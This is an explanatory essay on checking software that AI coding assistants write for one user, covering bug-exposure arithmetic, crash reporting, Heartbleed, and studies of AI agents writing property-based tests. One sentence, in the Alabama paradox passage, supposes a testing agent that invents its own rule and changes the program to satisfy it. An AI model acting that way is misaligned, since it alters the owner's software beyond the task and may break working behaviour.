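# Verifying one-off software made for a single user

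## What one-off software is, and what other users do for ordinary software

One-off software is software made on request for one person or household, with no other users to find its mistakes. The maker is increasingly an AI assistant, such as Claude Code or Codex, that takes a description in ordinary language, writes the program, may test it, and tells the user what it has done. A one-off program may rename a folder of photographs and then be deleted, or it may be a budgeting tool that its owner opens every week for years. Ordinary software gets much of its reliability from its many users, because a few of them notice when it goes wrong and some of those complain.

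People wrote programs for themselves long before assistants could do it for them. Ko, Abraham and colleagues call this end-user programming in their 2011 survey, *The State of the Art in End-User Software Engineering*, and define it as writing a program mainly for personal use. A teacher's spreadsheet of marks counts, and so does a script that a professional developer writes for one afternoon's work, because the definition depends on whom the program is for, not on how skilled its author is. They cite a projection that more than 55 million Americans would use spreadsheets and databases at work by 2012, compared with fewer than 3 million professional programmers. Mistakes could be expensive, as when a Texas oil firm lost millions of dollars in an acquisition because of an error in a spreadsheet formula.

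Those people typed the formulas themselves, but a user with an assistant never has to see the code. This is usually called "vibe coding", a term the programmer Andrej Karpathy coined in February 2025. Fowler (2026), in *Vibe Coding*, defines it as building a program by telling a language model what to make, trying the result and asking for changes, without looking at any of the code. Fowler thinks it suits disposable software used only by its author or by a close group who understand the risks, and warns that the program may behave incorrectly in ways its user cannot see.

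### A program that splits the bills

Suppose three people share a flat, and one of them asks an assistant for a program that splits the household bills by the number of nights each flatmate was home. The first version takes the total and each flatmate's number of nights, calculates each person's share, and rounds it to the nearest cent.

In a month when all three were home equally often, a bill of 100.00 gives three shares of 33.33, which add up to 99.99, a cent short. A bill of 90.00 gives three shares of 30.00, which add up exactly. A bill of 100.01 gives three shares of 33.34, so the flat collects a cent too much.

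A *bug* is a defect in the code, in this case the instruction to round each share separately. A *failure* is a run in which the program does something wrong, whether or not anyone notices. The bug is there every month, but it causes a failure only when the total does not divide evenly. A user who tries the program once, on a bill of 90.00, will conclude that it works.

The program has another flaw, which can produce errors larger than a cent. Energy bills often include a standing charge, a daily fee for being connected that doesn't depend on how much energy the flat uses. The user assumes that everyone pays an equal share of this fee, but never said so. Suppose a bill of 90.00 includes a standing charge of 18.00, and the three flatmates were home for 30, 20 and 10 nights. The program divides the whole bill by nights and charges them 45.00, 30.00 and 15.00. The user wanted each flatmate to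 pay 6.00 of the standing charge and only the other 72.00 to be divided by nights, which comes to 42.00, 30.00 and 18.00. The flatmate who was home for 30 nights overpays by 3.00.

The program does exactly what the user requested, which was to split the bills by nights. Deciding whether the result is a bug takes a *specification*, a precise statement of what the program must do, against which somebody can check it. The user supplied only one sentence, which did not mention the standing charge. The difference between what the user meant and what the program does is called the *intent gap*, and here it is 3.00.

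Checking also requires an *oracle*, which is a way to decide whether the output for a given input is right. An oracle can be a rule, another program or a person. The rule that the shares must add up to the bill is enough to catch the missing cent. It doesn't help with the standing charge, because 45.00, 30.00 and 15.00 do add up to 90.00. The only oracle for that is the user, who would have to think of looking.

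### Who can be hurt

How much this matters depends on what the user does with the program next. If the user runs it once for this month's bill, checks the three figures by hand and then deletes it, a bug that appears only on other bills does no harm.

The user may instead keep the program as a private tool, and then its inputs change. A flatmate moves out halfway through March, or a refund makes the total negative, and code that nobody has read runs on such a case for the first time. The user will also ask for changes, and Fowler points out that a request to improve one part of such a program can easily introduce errors in parts that should have stayed the same.

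Or the user puts the program on the web and sends the link to friends in other flats. The program then holds other people's names and payments, and strangers can reach it.

The programmer Simon Willison (2026) argues in *Vibe coding and agentic engineering are getting closer than I’d like* that vibe coding is fine for a personal tool where "if there's a bug it hurts only you", but "grossly irresponsible" for software that other people depend on. This seems right, but the number of users is a poor guide to who a bug can hurt. The bill-splitting program has one user but three people who pay. A script that runs once and emails a hundred wedding guests can embarrass its owner in front of all of them. A run-once script or private tool can hurt only its owner as long as it touches only the owner's money, files and accounts, while an app open to other people can always hurt someone else.

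Programs also move from personal to public use without anyone deciding that they should. Ko and colleagues treat the two as a continuum, since a program for five people differs little from one for fifty. They note that when a private program turns out to be useful to others, code "full of unexercised bugs" suddenly needs proper engineering. The shift can also happen through neglect. Lovable, a Stockholm company whose service builds web apps from a conversation, warns its customers that forgotten projects can stay published and connected to data with no owner.

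### How common it is

A script on somebody's laptop leaves no public trace, so the available figures come from companies that host what their users build. The newest figure is from Verna (2026), who is responsible for growth at Lovable. In *How did Lovable grow so fast?*, Verna put the number of new projects at 1.2 million a week in November 2026, or about 170,000 a day. Lovable had reported more than 100,000 a day in December 2025.

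Most of these are probably not meant as private tools. According to Lovable's *A first look at the build economy* (2026), which draws on usage data and a user survey, 80% of the people building are in non-technical roles, and 8 in 10 intend to make money from what they have built. In August 2026, Lovable counted more than 60 million projects since its launch and more than 900 million visits a month to the apps, or roughly 15 visits per project per month. If a few successful apps draw most of the traffic, as is usual on the web, the typical project has hardly any users and is close to one-off software, even if its maker wanted customers.

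Organisations are also building software for themselves. In *The Customer Is the Builder*, Malo, Yu and Qiu (2026) report a McKinsey survey from May and June 2026 with 1,719 responses from 97 nations. In it, 32% of respondents said their organisation had skipped at least one software purchase because it could build the functions with coding agents. Purchased software nevertheless gained share in US investment figures, and the survey doesn't show how much spending the home-made tools replaced or whether they are any good. Malo and colleagues also cite work by Demirer and colleagues, who found more new applications across software marketplaces but no corresponding rise in total use, which means fewer users for each program.

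People disagree about how far this will go. In April 2026 the security specialist Bruce Schneier, in *Cybersecurity in the Age of Instant Software*, described a future in which a person who needs a spreadsheet application has an AI write one and then deletes it after use, because that is easier than buying one. Schneier presents this as the extreme case and expects a mixture of long-lived commercial software and "instant software" that AIs keep writing, changing and deleting, some of which will stay on networks for a long time. Schneier focuses on attackers. One-off programs have some natural protection against them, because an outsider usually has no copy of the code to study and has little time to attack a program that exists for an afternoon, but this doesn't prevent the program from making calculation errors on its own.

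Kirsch (2026), in *The Flawed Ephemeral Software Hypothesis*, argues against the stronger claim that software in general is becoming disposable. Kirsch accepts that assistants already produce scripts and small apps cheaply enough to throw away, but reads the evidence on AI coding as showing mostly that lasting codebases have become easier to change. Generated code goes into ordinary engineering work, where version histories, tests and logs pile up around it. The reasons Kirsch gives for expecting this to continue are practical:

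- Odd cases come to light through real use, so a team that regenerates a program from scratch has to rediscover them or keep a record of them.
- New code has to work with old data and with other systems, whose quirks are often undocumented.
- People who use a program repeatedly come to rely on its details staying put.
- A description in ordinary language leaves many questions of behaviour open, and somebody has to settle them in a form as exact as code.

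Kirsch would reconsider if, within a few years, most new consumer and internal business applications were generated for brief use and were acceptably reliable.

Kirsch's case looks like the stronger one for company systems, but it has much less force for a household, which has little old data and no auditor. Kirsch's essay is also mainly about how long programs last, while the difficulty with one-off software comes from how few people use it. A bill-splitting program that its owner keeps for five years is durable but still has only one user.

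### What a community of users supplies

If the bill-splitting program were instead a popular app used by ten thousand households, its users would help to correct it, mostly without meaning to. They would give it varied real inputs, and some of them would notice wrong results. Their reports would reach someone who could fix the program, and everyone would then get the fix.

Other users first supply inputs, and everything else they do depends on these. Within a day, some household enters a bill that doesn't divide evenly by three. In August, another enters a bill for a month when everyone was away, and the program tries to divide by zero nights. The app's developers may never have thought of an empty flat, but they don't need to, because with ten thousand households, one of them will enter that case.

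Whether anyone notices an error depends on who sees the output. Out of ten thousand users, a few will add up the column, and a few will know how an energy bill is put together and see that the standing charge has gone to the wrong people. One such user is enough to catch the error. In the flat, the flatmate who stays home loses 3.00 a month but may see only a message with an amount to pay.

Even in ordinary software, a reported problem can go unfixed for years. *The age of personalized software*, a November 2025 essay by Sam Saffron, describes a confusing screen-sharing dialog in Hyprland, a program that manages windows on Linux. Somebody reported it in 2022, but the project depends mostly on one maintainer, and three years later Saffron was still struggling with the dialog. With an AI assistant, Saffron built a better version in about an hour. The models introduced a crash on closing, which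 Saffron found and fixed with the assistant's help. Saffron does not know the programming language well and thought it unfair to ask the maintainer to spend hours reviewing machine-written code, so the new version stayed private. Saffron calls the result "software for one".

Getting such a program repaired is easier than ever, because the assistant that wrote the code can usually change it in minutes. But the owner no longer benefits from other users finding bugs first. When one household finds a missing cent in a popular bill-splitting app, all ten thousand households that use the app get the fix, most of them before the bug has affected them. If each household had its own program, each would have to find its own bugs. Schneier counts the diversity of instant software as an advantage for defenders, since an attacker who finds a flaw in one program cannot use it on the next. For ordinary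 bugs the same diversity is a disadvantage, because finding a bug in one program doesn't help fix the others.

The loss may also extend to shared software. Malo and colleagues cite a theoretical model by Koren and colleagues, which predicts that when people use open-source code through an AI, the code's maintainers receive less of the feedback that supports their work. Someone who builds software for private use also cannot spread the development costs over many customers, as a vendor does. Malo and colleagues list in their breakdown of building costs verification and the expected cost of failure separately from the cost of writing the code, and they leave open whether better assistants lower those two as well.

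An assistant's maker could restore some of the sharing, since it sees what happens across millions of projects. Lovable says that its system learns from aggregate patterns which choices lead to good outcomes, and that every builder benefits. This might well make the next bill-splitting program better, but it is less clear that it would help the ones already running. Lovable's examples of good outcomes are also revenue, improved workflows and business growth, and a missing cent would not show up in any of these.

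Use also helps people decide whether to trust a program. Willison used to judge an unfamiliar project by its tests, documentation and history of changes, which together suggested that somebody had taken care. An assistant can now produce all three in half an hour, and Willison admits to being unable to tell the difference by looking, even when the project is Willison's own. Willison now values use by a real person, and prefers a program that its owner has run every day for two weeks to one the assistant has just written by a wide margin. That rule is reasonable, but two weeks of daily use is only about fourteen runs, all on one person's inputs and with one person watching. A program that splits a monthly bill would need more than a year to reach fourteen runs.

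## Theory: how many runs it takes for a bug to show

Suppose a program has a bug that makes it fail once in 10,000 runs. The *failure rate*, written p, is the probability that a run on an input drawn from real use ends in a failure, so here p is 0.0001. One run goes right with probability 1 − p. If the runs are independent of each other, n of them all go right with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, and the chance that the bug causes at least one failure is

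1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

A single user who makes 50 runs has a 0.5% chance of meeting the bug. If 100,000 people make 50 runs each, the program runs five million times and the bug causes about 500 failures. Each of those people has the same 0.5% chance, but the developers need only one of them to complain. A lone user would need about 6,900 runs for an even chance of meeting the bug, which would take nearly 580 years at one bill a month.

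The bugs in the bill-splitting program appear at very different rates. When all three flatmates were home equally often, two totals out of three leave a remainder, so the program is a cent out on two bills in three. Over three such bills, the chance that this bug appears at least once is 96%. The program also divides by zero in a month when everyone is away, which is much rarer. If a household has one such month every ten years, p is 1 in 120, and the chance of hitting the bug in five years of monthly runs is 39%. Among ten thousand such households, about 83 would hit it in an average month.

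Runs from a single household are not really independent, though. A flat that had no refund this year will probably have none next year, so its failure rate for a bug in handling refunds is close to zero until it changes supplier. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that a program's reliability varies considerably from one user to another. According to Shape of Code's *Non-trivial data analysis using coding agents* (2026), this is because users choose which parts of the code run and supply the inputs that trigger the mistakes. Fifty runs by one household therefore test fewer situations than one run each by fifty households, and 0.5% is if anything too high for a typical lone user.

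### Bugs that the owner never meets

A lone user doesn't need 100,000 strangers to find a single rare bug whose failures do little harm, because 99.5% of lone users never meet it. Until somebody repairs the bug, a user of a popular program suffers just as many failures from it, on average, as a lone user does.

Someone who installs a popular app in its third year gets it after its most common bugs have been repaired, but the owner of a one-off program is always its first user and doesn't benefit from earlier repairs. A new program may also have many bugs, and the owner is exposed to all of them at once.

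A program with 40 bugs might have ten that each fail once in 100 runs, ten once in 1,000, ten once in 10,000 and ten once in 100,000. If no two of them fail on the same input, the program's failure rate is 0.1 + 0.01 + 0.001 + 0.0001, or about 0.11, which is one run in nine. If users report every failure and the developers fix the bug at once without introducing another, a bug with rate p remains after n runs with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The expected failure rate after n runs is then the sum of p(1 − p)ⁿ over the 40 bugs.

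| Runs so far | Expected failure rate | Bugs expected to remain |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.11 | 40 |
| 50 | 0.071 | 36 |
| 1,000 | 0.0047 | 23 |
| 10,000 | 0.0005 | 13 |
| 100,000 | 0.00004 | 4 |

A lone owner who runs the program 50 times can expect four or five failures, and the program will still fail on one run in 14 after that. Only about one in 44 people who start using the program after its first 10,000 runs will see any failure in 50 runs. Thirteen bugs remain at that point, and the objection that hardly anyone will encounter them is correct for those bugs.

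Two hundred households could supply 10,000 runs with 50 each, so a mass market isn't necessary. But it is optimistic to assume that users report every failure. If r is the probability that someone recognises a failure and reports it, the chance of discovery becomes 1 − (1 − rp)ⁿ. With r at one in a hundred, 10,000 runs remove about as many bugs as 100 runs would if every failure were reported, and the failure rate is still near 0.047. Failures can also go unnoticed by an owner who never adds up the shares, and that owner has far fewer runs.

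Real programs have improved in much the same way as the hypothetical example with 40 bugs. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, a 1993 paper by the NASA researchers Butler and Finelli, reproduces figures from an experiment by Nagel and Skrivan. One program failed on 98% of inputs after its first repair, 11% after its second and 0.26% after its third. The next three repairs together only reduced the rate to 0.08%.

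Littlewood and Strigini give a longer record, from tests of a command and control system. Between the 40th failure and the 130th, the total running time grew almost twelvefold, while the estimated time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. Their explanation is that bugs with high failure rates tend to show up first. As testing goes on, failures become rarer and each repair improves reliability less.

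Edward Adams's 1984 study, *Optimizing Preventive Service of Software Products*, shows how long a bug can stay hidden. It analysed the design errors that IBM's customers reported from 1975 to 1980. Ladkin (2005), in *Taking Software Seriously*, summarises its best-known result: a third of the faults could each be expected to cause a failure less than once in 60,000 months of operation, or 5,000 years. A single customer would almost never encounter a given one of these faults, and it takes thousands of installations for such a fault to show up within a year or so.

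Adams's practical advice partly supports the objection. Most of the benefit of installing fixes in advance came from a fairly small number of high-rate bugs, which appeared early in a program's life. For most of the bugs that turned up after some hundreds of months of use, a typical customer did better to install a fix only after the bug caused trouble, because any fix could introduce a new error. This advice suits software that other people have already run for hundreds of months, but a one-off program still has its high-rate bugs when its owner starts to use it.

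### What a run of successes establishes

An owner who has seen no failures can use the same formula to estimate how reliable the program is. If the failure rate is p, the chance of n successes in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. This equals 5% when p is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. Any higher failure rate would have had a more than 95% chance of producing at least one failure, so after n runs without a failure, 3/n is an upper bound on the failure rate at 95% confidence.

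The bound is weak for the number of runs one person makes. For the fourteen runs in Willison's two-week test, the exact bound is 19%, since the approximation is rough at that size. A program that fails on one run in ten has a 23% chance of completing all fourteen without a failure. Fifty clean runs lower the bound to 6%.

Littlewood and Strigini prefer a Bayesian calculation, which gives the probability of future failures directly. They find that, for an observer with no prior opinion about the program, a period without failures gives an even chance of another equally long one. After two years without failures, the owner of the bill-splitting program could put the chance of two more at 50%.

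Lowering the bound to one in 10,000 takes 30,000 clean runs. At one run per monthly bill, that would take 2,500 years, but a computer that needs a tenth of a second for each run can finish in 50 minutes.

The bound holds only if the test inputs resemble real use, and they often don't. Suppose a test script picks each flatmate's nights at random from 0 to 30. All three numbers are zero only once in 29,791 tests on average, so a set of 30,000 tests has a 37% chance of never trying the empty flat. If every test passes, the tester will conclude that the failure rate is below one in 10,000. For a household that has an empty month every ten years, the real rate is one in 120. A tester who thinks of the empty flat can add it by hand, and scripts that generate test inputs can favour odd cases. This finds more bugs, but the share of tests that fail no longer estimates the failure rate in use.

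Changes to the program also undermine the bound. Littlewood and Strigini note that a bad repair can make a program worse by any amount, and the only way they see to gain confidence in a repair is to run the program for a long time afterwards. If the owner of a household tool asks for a new feature every month, it never builds up much of a record from use. A computer can at least repeat the 30,000 tests after every change.

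Butler and Finelli worked out where this kind of testing stops being practical. They considered software on which lives depend, such as flight control, which can be required to have a failure probability of one in a billion for a ten-hour mission. At that rate, a tester running one copy would wait more than a million years, on average, to see a single failure. With 10,000 copies, the wait would still be 114 years. Extrapolating from earlier repairs doesn't help either. For the program that began at 98%, finding just the last bug on the way to this standard would take about 340,000 years. Testing also can't establish that separately written versions of a program fail independently at such low rates, because joint failures can be common enough to be unsafe yet too rare to appear in any feasible test.

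A program that splits bills needs far less reliability than this, and programs that rarely receive input take much less time to test. Butler and Finelli calculate that if a program receives one input a month and each test takes a tenth of a second, the expected test time for the same standard falls to 16 days. But they warn that someone also has to check whether each answer is right, which often takes much longer than the run. Checking 30,000 split bills at one minute each would take 500 hours.

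### Reports from a billion computers

*Debugging in the (Very) Large* (Glerum, Kinshumann and colleagues, 2009) describes ten years of Windows Error Reporting, Microsoft's system for collecting failure reports from users. By then it covered about a billion computers. When a program crashes, or stops responding for five seconds, Windows makes a short label from the program's name, its version and the place in the code where it stopped. If the user agrees, Windows sends the label to Microsoft. Microsoft groups reports that probably come from the same bug, and its programmers start with the largest groups.

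For more than 90% of reports, Microsoft already has enough data and needs only the label. When programmers need more, the service requests a partial copy of the program's memory from the next computers that hit the bug. It also directs users to a fix if one exists. In 2009 it did so for 47% of crash reports from the Windows kernel, the core of the system.

The reports followed the same pattern as the 40 bugs. In the Office programs that Glerum and colleagues examined, fewer than 1% of the groups accounted for a quarter of the reports, while about 90% of the groups together accounted for another quarter. Reports from people trying early versions of Windows Vista led its programmers to over 5,000 bugs, after they had already fixed more than 100,000 others with tools that analyse code. The system also found bugs in Windows NT and Office that had existed for over five years and caused failures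 too rarely for anyone to isolate them in a laboratory.

Glerum and colleagues had failure reports from so many computers that they could treat a failure that appeared only once as probably an error in the sorting, because in their experience real bugs always appeared more than once. But a real bug in a one-off program may appear only once in the program's life, or never.

The system is much less useful for finding wrong results, because it responds only to crashes, freezes, failed installations and similar events, or to checks that programmers put in their own code. In the bill-splitting program, the empty flat would probably cause a crash, which would trigger a report. The missing cent would trigger one only if the program checked that the shares add up, and the error over the standing charge would pass even that check.

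People can report that kind of error, but their reports are harder to act on. Across several Microsoft products, bugs that the system reported were 4.5 to 5.1 times as likely to be fixed as bugs that people reported directly. Glerum and colleagues point out that the automatic reports record the program's internal state, whereas people describe symptoms. An assistant could easily add crash reporting to a one-off program, but all the reports would come from one household unless the assistant's maker pooled them across programs.

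### Many users, few readers

*The Cathedral and the Bazaar*, Eric Raymond's essay on open-source development from the late 1990s, says that "given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow." Raymond named this Linus's law after Linus Torvalds, who created Linux. He meant that with enough testers and fellow developers, almost every problem will soon be understood by somebody. The formula gives this some support for bugs that ordinary use triggers, since a million runs have a 63% chance of triggering a one-in-a-million bug.

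The usual counterexample is Heartbleed, a bug in OpenSSL, a free library that many websites used to encrypt their traffic. It was disclosed in April 2014, after about two years in released versions. OpenSSL let one computer send another a short message, state its length and ask for it back, but did not check the stated length against the real one. An attacker could send a few bytes, claim to have sent 64 kilobytes, and receive whatever lay next to the message in the server's memory, which might include passwords or encryption keys.

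Ordinary browsers stated the true length, so the failure rate p in ordinary use was practically zero. With p that small, the chance of seeing no failure in n connections, (1 − p)ⁿ, stays close to 1 even when n is in the billions. An attack didn't crash the server either, so users had nothing to notice.

PHP, a programming language that had critical flaws, is used even more widely. It is behind up to 70% of the world's websites, according to CBS News' *What to know about the PHP bug affecting 70% of the world's websites* (2026), which describes the weakness as longstanding. Constantin's *PHP2Shell* (2026) reports that two flaws let an attacker without a login run code on almost any server that used PHP. The security firm Calif found the first in August 2026 with help from an OpenAI model, during an OpenAI-funded audit of PHP's source code. Google's Wiz team found the flaws independently some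 weeks later, using models from both companies. The PHP project released fixes on 21 October.

Both audits came after years of use on a very large number of servers. An audit can find a bug that ordinary inputs never trigger, because it doesn't depend on how often the program fails in use. Linus's law conflates a program's users with the people who read its code, but a program can have millions of users and very few careful readers.

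Even Linux has kept some flaws for a long time. Shape of Code's *Good enough reliability models* shows how long 2,860 security vulnerabilities in the Linux kernel survived. The survival curve falls fairly steeply for the first 1,000 days and then slowly for more than 16 years.

This is partly good news for one-off programs. A household program is short enough for an assistant to reread in full after writing it, which is more attention than many popular programs used to get. But Calif cautioned that no model could yet find all bugs from simple prompts. It also said that knowing PHP's history had mattered more than the model, and a newly written program has no history to learn from.

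The PHP flaws were also memory-handling errors, which are wrong whatever a program is for, so an auditor can recognise them without asking the users what they want. The standing-charge error is harder to find this way. An assistant that knows about energy bills might think to ask, but it can't tell from the code what the flatmates consider fair.

### What a computer can replace

In under an hour, a computer can run the bill-splitting program more times than 200 households would in ten years. It can also check every result against a simple rule, for example that the shares add up to the bill.

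Realistic inputs are harder to supply, because a tester has to imagine the odd cases that real households enter. The occasional user who recognises a wrong share is also hard to replace. If the test has no way to detect an error, r is zero, and no number of runs will reveal it.

The theory also leaves open how much this matters for the programs that assistants write today, because it takes the number of bugs and their failure rates as given. If a typical household program has one bug that fails once in 100,000 runs, having no other users to find bugs will hardly matter to its owner. If it has ten that each fail once in 100 runs, the owner will meet about one failure in the first ten runs. Only tests of actual programs can show which case is closer to the truth.

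## Experiments on testing: checking general properties on many generated inputs

To test the bill-splitting program on 30,000 bills, a tester needs a way to produce the bills and a way to judge the results without working out every answer by hand. Property-based testing helps with both. The tester writes down a *property*, a statement about the program's behaviour that must be true for every valid input, and a software library generates inputs and looks for one that violates the property. An ordinary test checks one example whose answer the tester already knows, for instance that a bill of 90.00 gives three shares of 30.00 when everyone was home equally often.

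Claessen and Hughes's *QuickCheck* (2000) introduced the method with a tool for the programming language Haskell. The programmer writes properties as Haskell functions, and the tool tests them on random inputs. MacIver's *Hypothesis 1.0 is out* (2015) announced a Python library that builds on QuickCheck, and several of the experiments below use it. In Ravi and Coblenz's study of 40 Python projects, cited in Shukla, Gupta and colleagues' *Spec-Driven PBT* (2026), each property-based test caught about 50 times as many deliberately planted errors as the average ordinary test. Programmers nevertheless wrote few property-based tests, mostly because good properties are hard to think of, but an assistant can now propose properties in seconds.

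### A test for the bill splitter

In Hypothesis, a test that the shares add up takes five lines. Amounts are in cents, and `split` is the program under test.

```python
@given(total=st.integers(1, 100_000),
       nights=st.lists(st.integers(0, 31), min_size=3, max_size=3))
def test_shares_add_up(total, nights):
    assume(sum(nights) > 0)
    assert sum(split(total, nights)) == total
```

The first two lines are the *input generator*. It draws a total between 0.01 and 1,000.00, and between 0 and 31 nights for each flatmate. The line with `assume` sets the *precondition*, which an input must meet to be valid. At least one person must have been home for at least one night, and Hypothesis discards any draw for which this is false. The last line is the oracle, which runs the program and checks the property on the result.

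Naziri, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *A Multi-Domain Study on the Effectiveness of LLMs at Writing Property-Based Tests*, write the general claim behind such a test as

∀x: pre(x) ⇒ P(x, f(x))

The property P must hold between x and the program's output f(x) for every input x that satisfies the precondition. There are usually too many inputs to try them all, so the library tests a sample. Hypothesis draws 100 inputs by default.

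For the original program, which rounds each share separately, 100 random bills are plenty to reveal the error. With three flatmates and arbitrary numbers of nights, the shares miss the total by a cent on about one bill in four. For example, the program splits a bill of 618.34 for 23, 4 and 17 nights into 323.22, 56.21 and 238.90, which add up to 618.33.

That failure is hard to read, so Hypothesis *shrinks* it by trying smaller numbers, keeping any change that still makes the test fail, and stopping when it finds nothing simpler. Here the simplest failing input is a bill of 0.01 with 0, 1 and 1 nights. Two people owe half a cent each. If halves round up, both pay a cent and the flat collects 0.02. Python's own rounding takes halves to the nearest even number, so both pay nothing. Either way, the example shows fairly clearly that the problem is rounding each share separately.

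The fix is to round every share down and then add back the missing cents one at a time, starting with the shares that were rounded down the most. For the bill of 618.34, rounding down leaves one cent over. The share of the flatmate with 17 nights was rounded down by 0.41 of a cent, more than the other two, so that flatmate now pays 238.91. If all three shares are rounded down by the same amount, as when 100.00 is split in a month when all three stayed the same number of nights, the program needs a rule for ties. Starting at the top of the list, for example, gives shares of 33.34, 33.33 and 33.33.

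The shares always add up to the total. Each person loses less than one cent to rounding, so with three people there are at most two cents to hand out. This method also never charges a flatmate who was away, because that person's exact share is zero and loses nothing to rounding, and there are always fewer leftover cents than people who lost a fraction.

### What an oracle can miss

A program that charges the whole bill to the first flatmate also passes the test. The rule that the shares must add up to the bill is a partial oracle, meaning that every correct answer satisfies it but so do many wrong ones. Naziri and colleagues give the standard example of a sorting routine tested only for whether its output is in order. A routine that loses some of the numbers but sorts the rest passes. To catch this error, the test must also check that the output contains the same numbers as the input.

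For the bill splitter, the tester could add a rule that each share must be within a cent of total × nights ÷ all nights. Together the two rules would catch almost any arithmetic mistake. But on the bill of 90.00 with a standing charge, the new rule accepts 45.00, 30.00 and 15.00 and rejects the 42.00, 30.00 and 18.00 that the user wanted.

Testers can build an oracle in several ways when nobody knows the exact answer in advance. The last column of the table gives each method's share of the 500 tests that Naziri and colleagues sampled from an AI agent's work.

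| Oracle | What it checks | For the bill splitter | Share of tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contract | one output against a stated condition | the shares add up to the total | 54% |
| Metamorphic | two runs whose inputs differ in a known way | doubling everybody's nights changes no share | 21% |
| Differential | the output of another implementation | a new version agrees with the old one on bills without a standing charge | 19% |
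| Round trip | an operation followed by its inverse | a saved bill is the same when reloaded | 3.5% |

Most of the remaining tests checked only that the program did not crash. A round-trip test can't check the splitting itself, because 10 nights each and 20 nights each give the same shares, so the nights can't be recovered from them. The test becomes useful once the program stores past bills. The differential check suits a private tool that keeps changing, since the old version is always available. It can also compare programs that an assistant writes separately from the same request.

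Metamorphic rules are easy to get wrong. The repaired program breaks the plausible rule that nobody should pay less when the bill goes up by a cent and the nights stay the same. For 30, 30 and 10 nights, it splits 99.99 into 42.85, 42.85 and 14.29, but it splits 100.00 into 42.86, 42.86 and 14.28, so the third flatmate pays a cent less when the bill is a cent higher. Mathematicians call this the Alabama paradox, because the same method would once have given Alabama fewer seats in a larger US House of Representatives. Whether it counts as a bug is up to the flatmates, who would probably not care. A testing agent that invented the rule and changed the program to satisfy it would waste effort and might break something else.

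### Inputs that the generator never draws

The five-line test also has two gaps. The totals it generates start at 0.01, so they never include a refund, and `assume` discards every month in which the flat was empty. The test therefore can't detect that the repaired program, like the original, divides by zero in an empty month.

A refund can cause the missing-cent error again. Many programming languages drop the fraction when they divide whole numbers, which rounds negative results up. A refund of −100.00 split among three flatmates then gives each −33.33 and leaves −0.01. Code that hands out leftover cents only while their number is above zero will not assign this negative cent to anyone.

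Jing, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PBT-Bench*, found that AI agents often write property-based tests whose generated inputs miss bugs. They planted 365 bugs in 40 Python libraries, choosing bugs that generic random inputs would almost never trigger, and asked agents to find them by writing property-based tests from the documentation. Agents found between 42% and 83% of the bugs, depending on which of nine models they used. In a sample of the missed bugs, 31% were missed because an `assume` line discarded the inputs that would have failed, and another 31% because the generator's range did not include them.

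The instructions made a large difference too. Claude Opus 4.8 found 81% of the bugs when Jing and colleagues told it to use Hypothesis and cover the whole documentation. It found 39% when they asked it only to write a test that fails, because it usually stopped after the first bug. Shukla and colleagues later ran Claude Opus 5 on the same planted bugs, and it found 88%. These agents had good documentation and advance notice that there were bugs to find.

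The user of a household program can close some of the gaps by asking the assistant which inputs the test leaves out. A person who can't read code can still judge an answer like "The test ignores refunds and months when everyone is away." If the user's rule is that everyone pays an equal part of the standing charge, that rule also determines how to split most of the bill for a month when everyone is away, since the bill may include little else.

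### Results on widely used software

*Can Large Language Models Write Good Property-Based Tests?* (Vikram, Lemieux and colleagues, 2023) was the first study of language models as writers of property-based tests. The researchers gave models the documentation of single Python functions. Even in the best configuration, only about 41% of the tests ran without an error and passed on the library.

*Agentic Property-Based Testing* (Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues, 2025) describes an AI agent, Agentic-PBT, that reads a Python module and its documentation, proposes properties, writes Hypothesis tests and runs them. When a test fails, the agent reports a bug only if it judges that the fault lies in the module rather than the test. It produced 984 reports on 933 modules from 100 packages.

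Two of the researchers then judged 50 reports, sampled from the 80% that a model had ranked highest. They considered 28 to be real bugs and 16 worth reporting to the code's maintainers. Before discussing the cases, the two often disagreed, with an agreement score of 0.31, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A stricter ranking did better, and 18 of its 21 top reports were real bugs. If 56% of all 984 reports are real bugs, as in the sample of 50, each real bug cost about $10 to find.

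One of the real bugs resembles the missing cent. A function in a package for Amazon's cloud service was supposed to split a dictionary (a lookup table) into pieces. The agent tested whether joining the pieces gave back the original, and found that the function kept returning the first piece.

Another report shows that maintainers can recognize a deliberate choice that the agent mistakes for a bug. The agent assumed that a function that calculates the date of Easter should always return a Sunday, and found years in which it did not. The maintainers replied that this was intended, because the function can return dates in the older Julian calendar, though they agreed that it was confusing. Maaz and colleagues list the agent's inability to tell bugs from deliberate choices as a general limitation.

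Naziri and colleagues extended Agentic-PBT from Python packages to ten programs in five domains: deep learning libraries, databases, system software, compilers, and engines that serve language models. They used Claude Opus 5 for most of the work and filed 180 bug reports. Other people had independently reported 44 of the bugs. Of the remaining 136, maintainers have confirmed 65 as new, rejected three, and not yet answered 68.

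Only 24 of the 180 bugs caused a crash, an uncaught error or a hang. The other 156 produced wrong results, which would never be caught by collecting crash reports. For example, a program that lists the times of scheduled jobs included midnight on a Monday for a job that, according to the program's manual, should not run on Mondays. The agent had written a 92-line model of the manual to determine the correct times.

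The rejection rate is low partly because people sorted the failures before reporting bugs. Naziri and colleagues sampled 30 different failures from one run of the agent's finished tests and judged 9 to be real bugs (30%, with an interval of 17% to 48%). They used an AI agent to discard false alarms, and they read every bug and reproduced it on a recent version before filing it.

### What a one-off program lacks

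The agent's success also depended on documentation. Naziri and colleagues traced the property behind each sampled test to its source, which was documentation in 78% of cases and the program's code in another 14%. The agent relied on its general knowledge alone in fewer than 1% of cases. That isn't surprising, since it is instructed to test only properties stated explicitly in the code.

A one-off program may have comments and a manual, but the assistant wrote them from the same reading of the request as the code. If the assistant wrongly took "split by nights" to cover the standing charge, the comments will repeat the mistake, and a test based on them will pass. These results are therefore weak evidence of how well an agent would do with only general knowledge and a one-sentence request.

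Mughal and Bilal (2026), in *LLM-Based Test Oracles*, propose asking what someone could cite to defend an oracle's verdict. In just over half of the 83 studies they reviewed, the oracle reached its verdict without any specification. The verdict on the missing cent is easy to defend because nobody disputes that the shares of a bill should add up to the bill. Many household programs have similar rules, which an assistant can test without asking anyone. For example, a script that renames photographs should not lose any, and a budget's categories should add up to its total.

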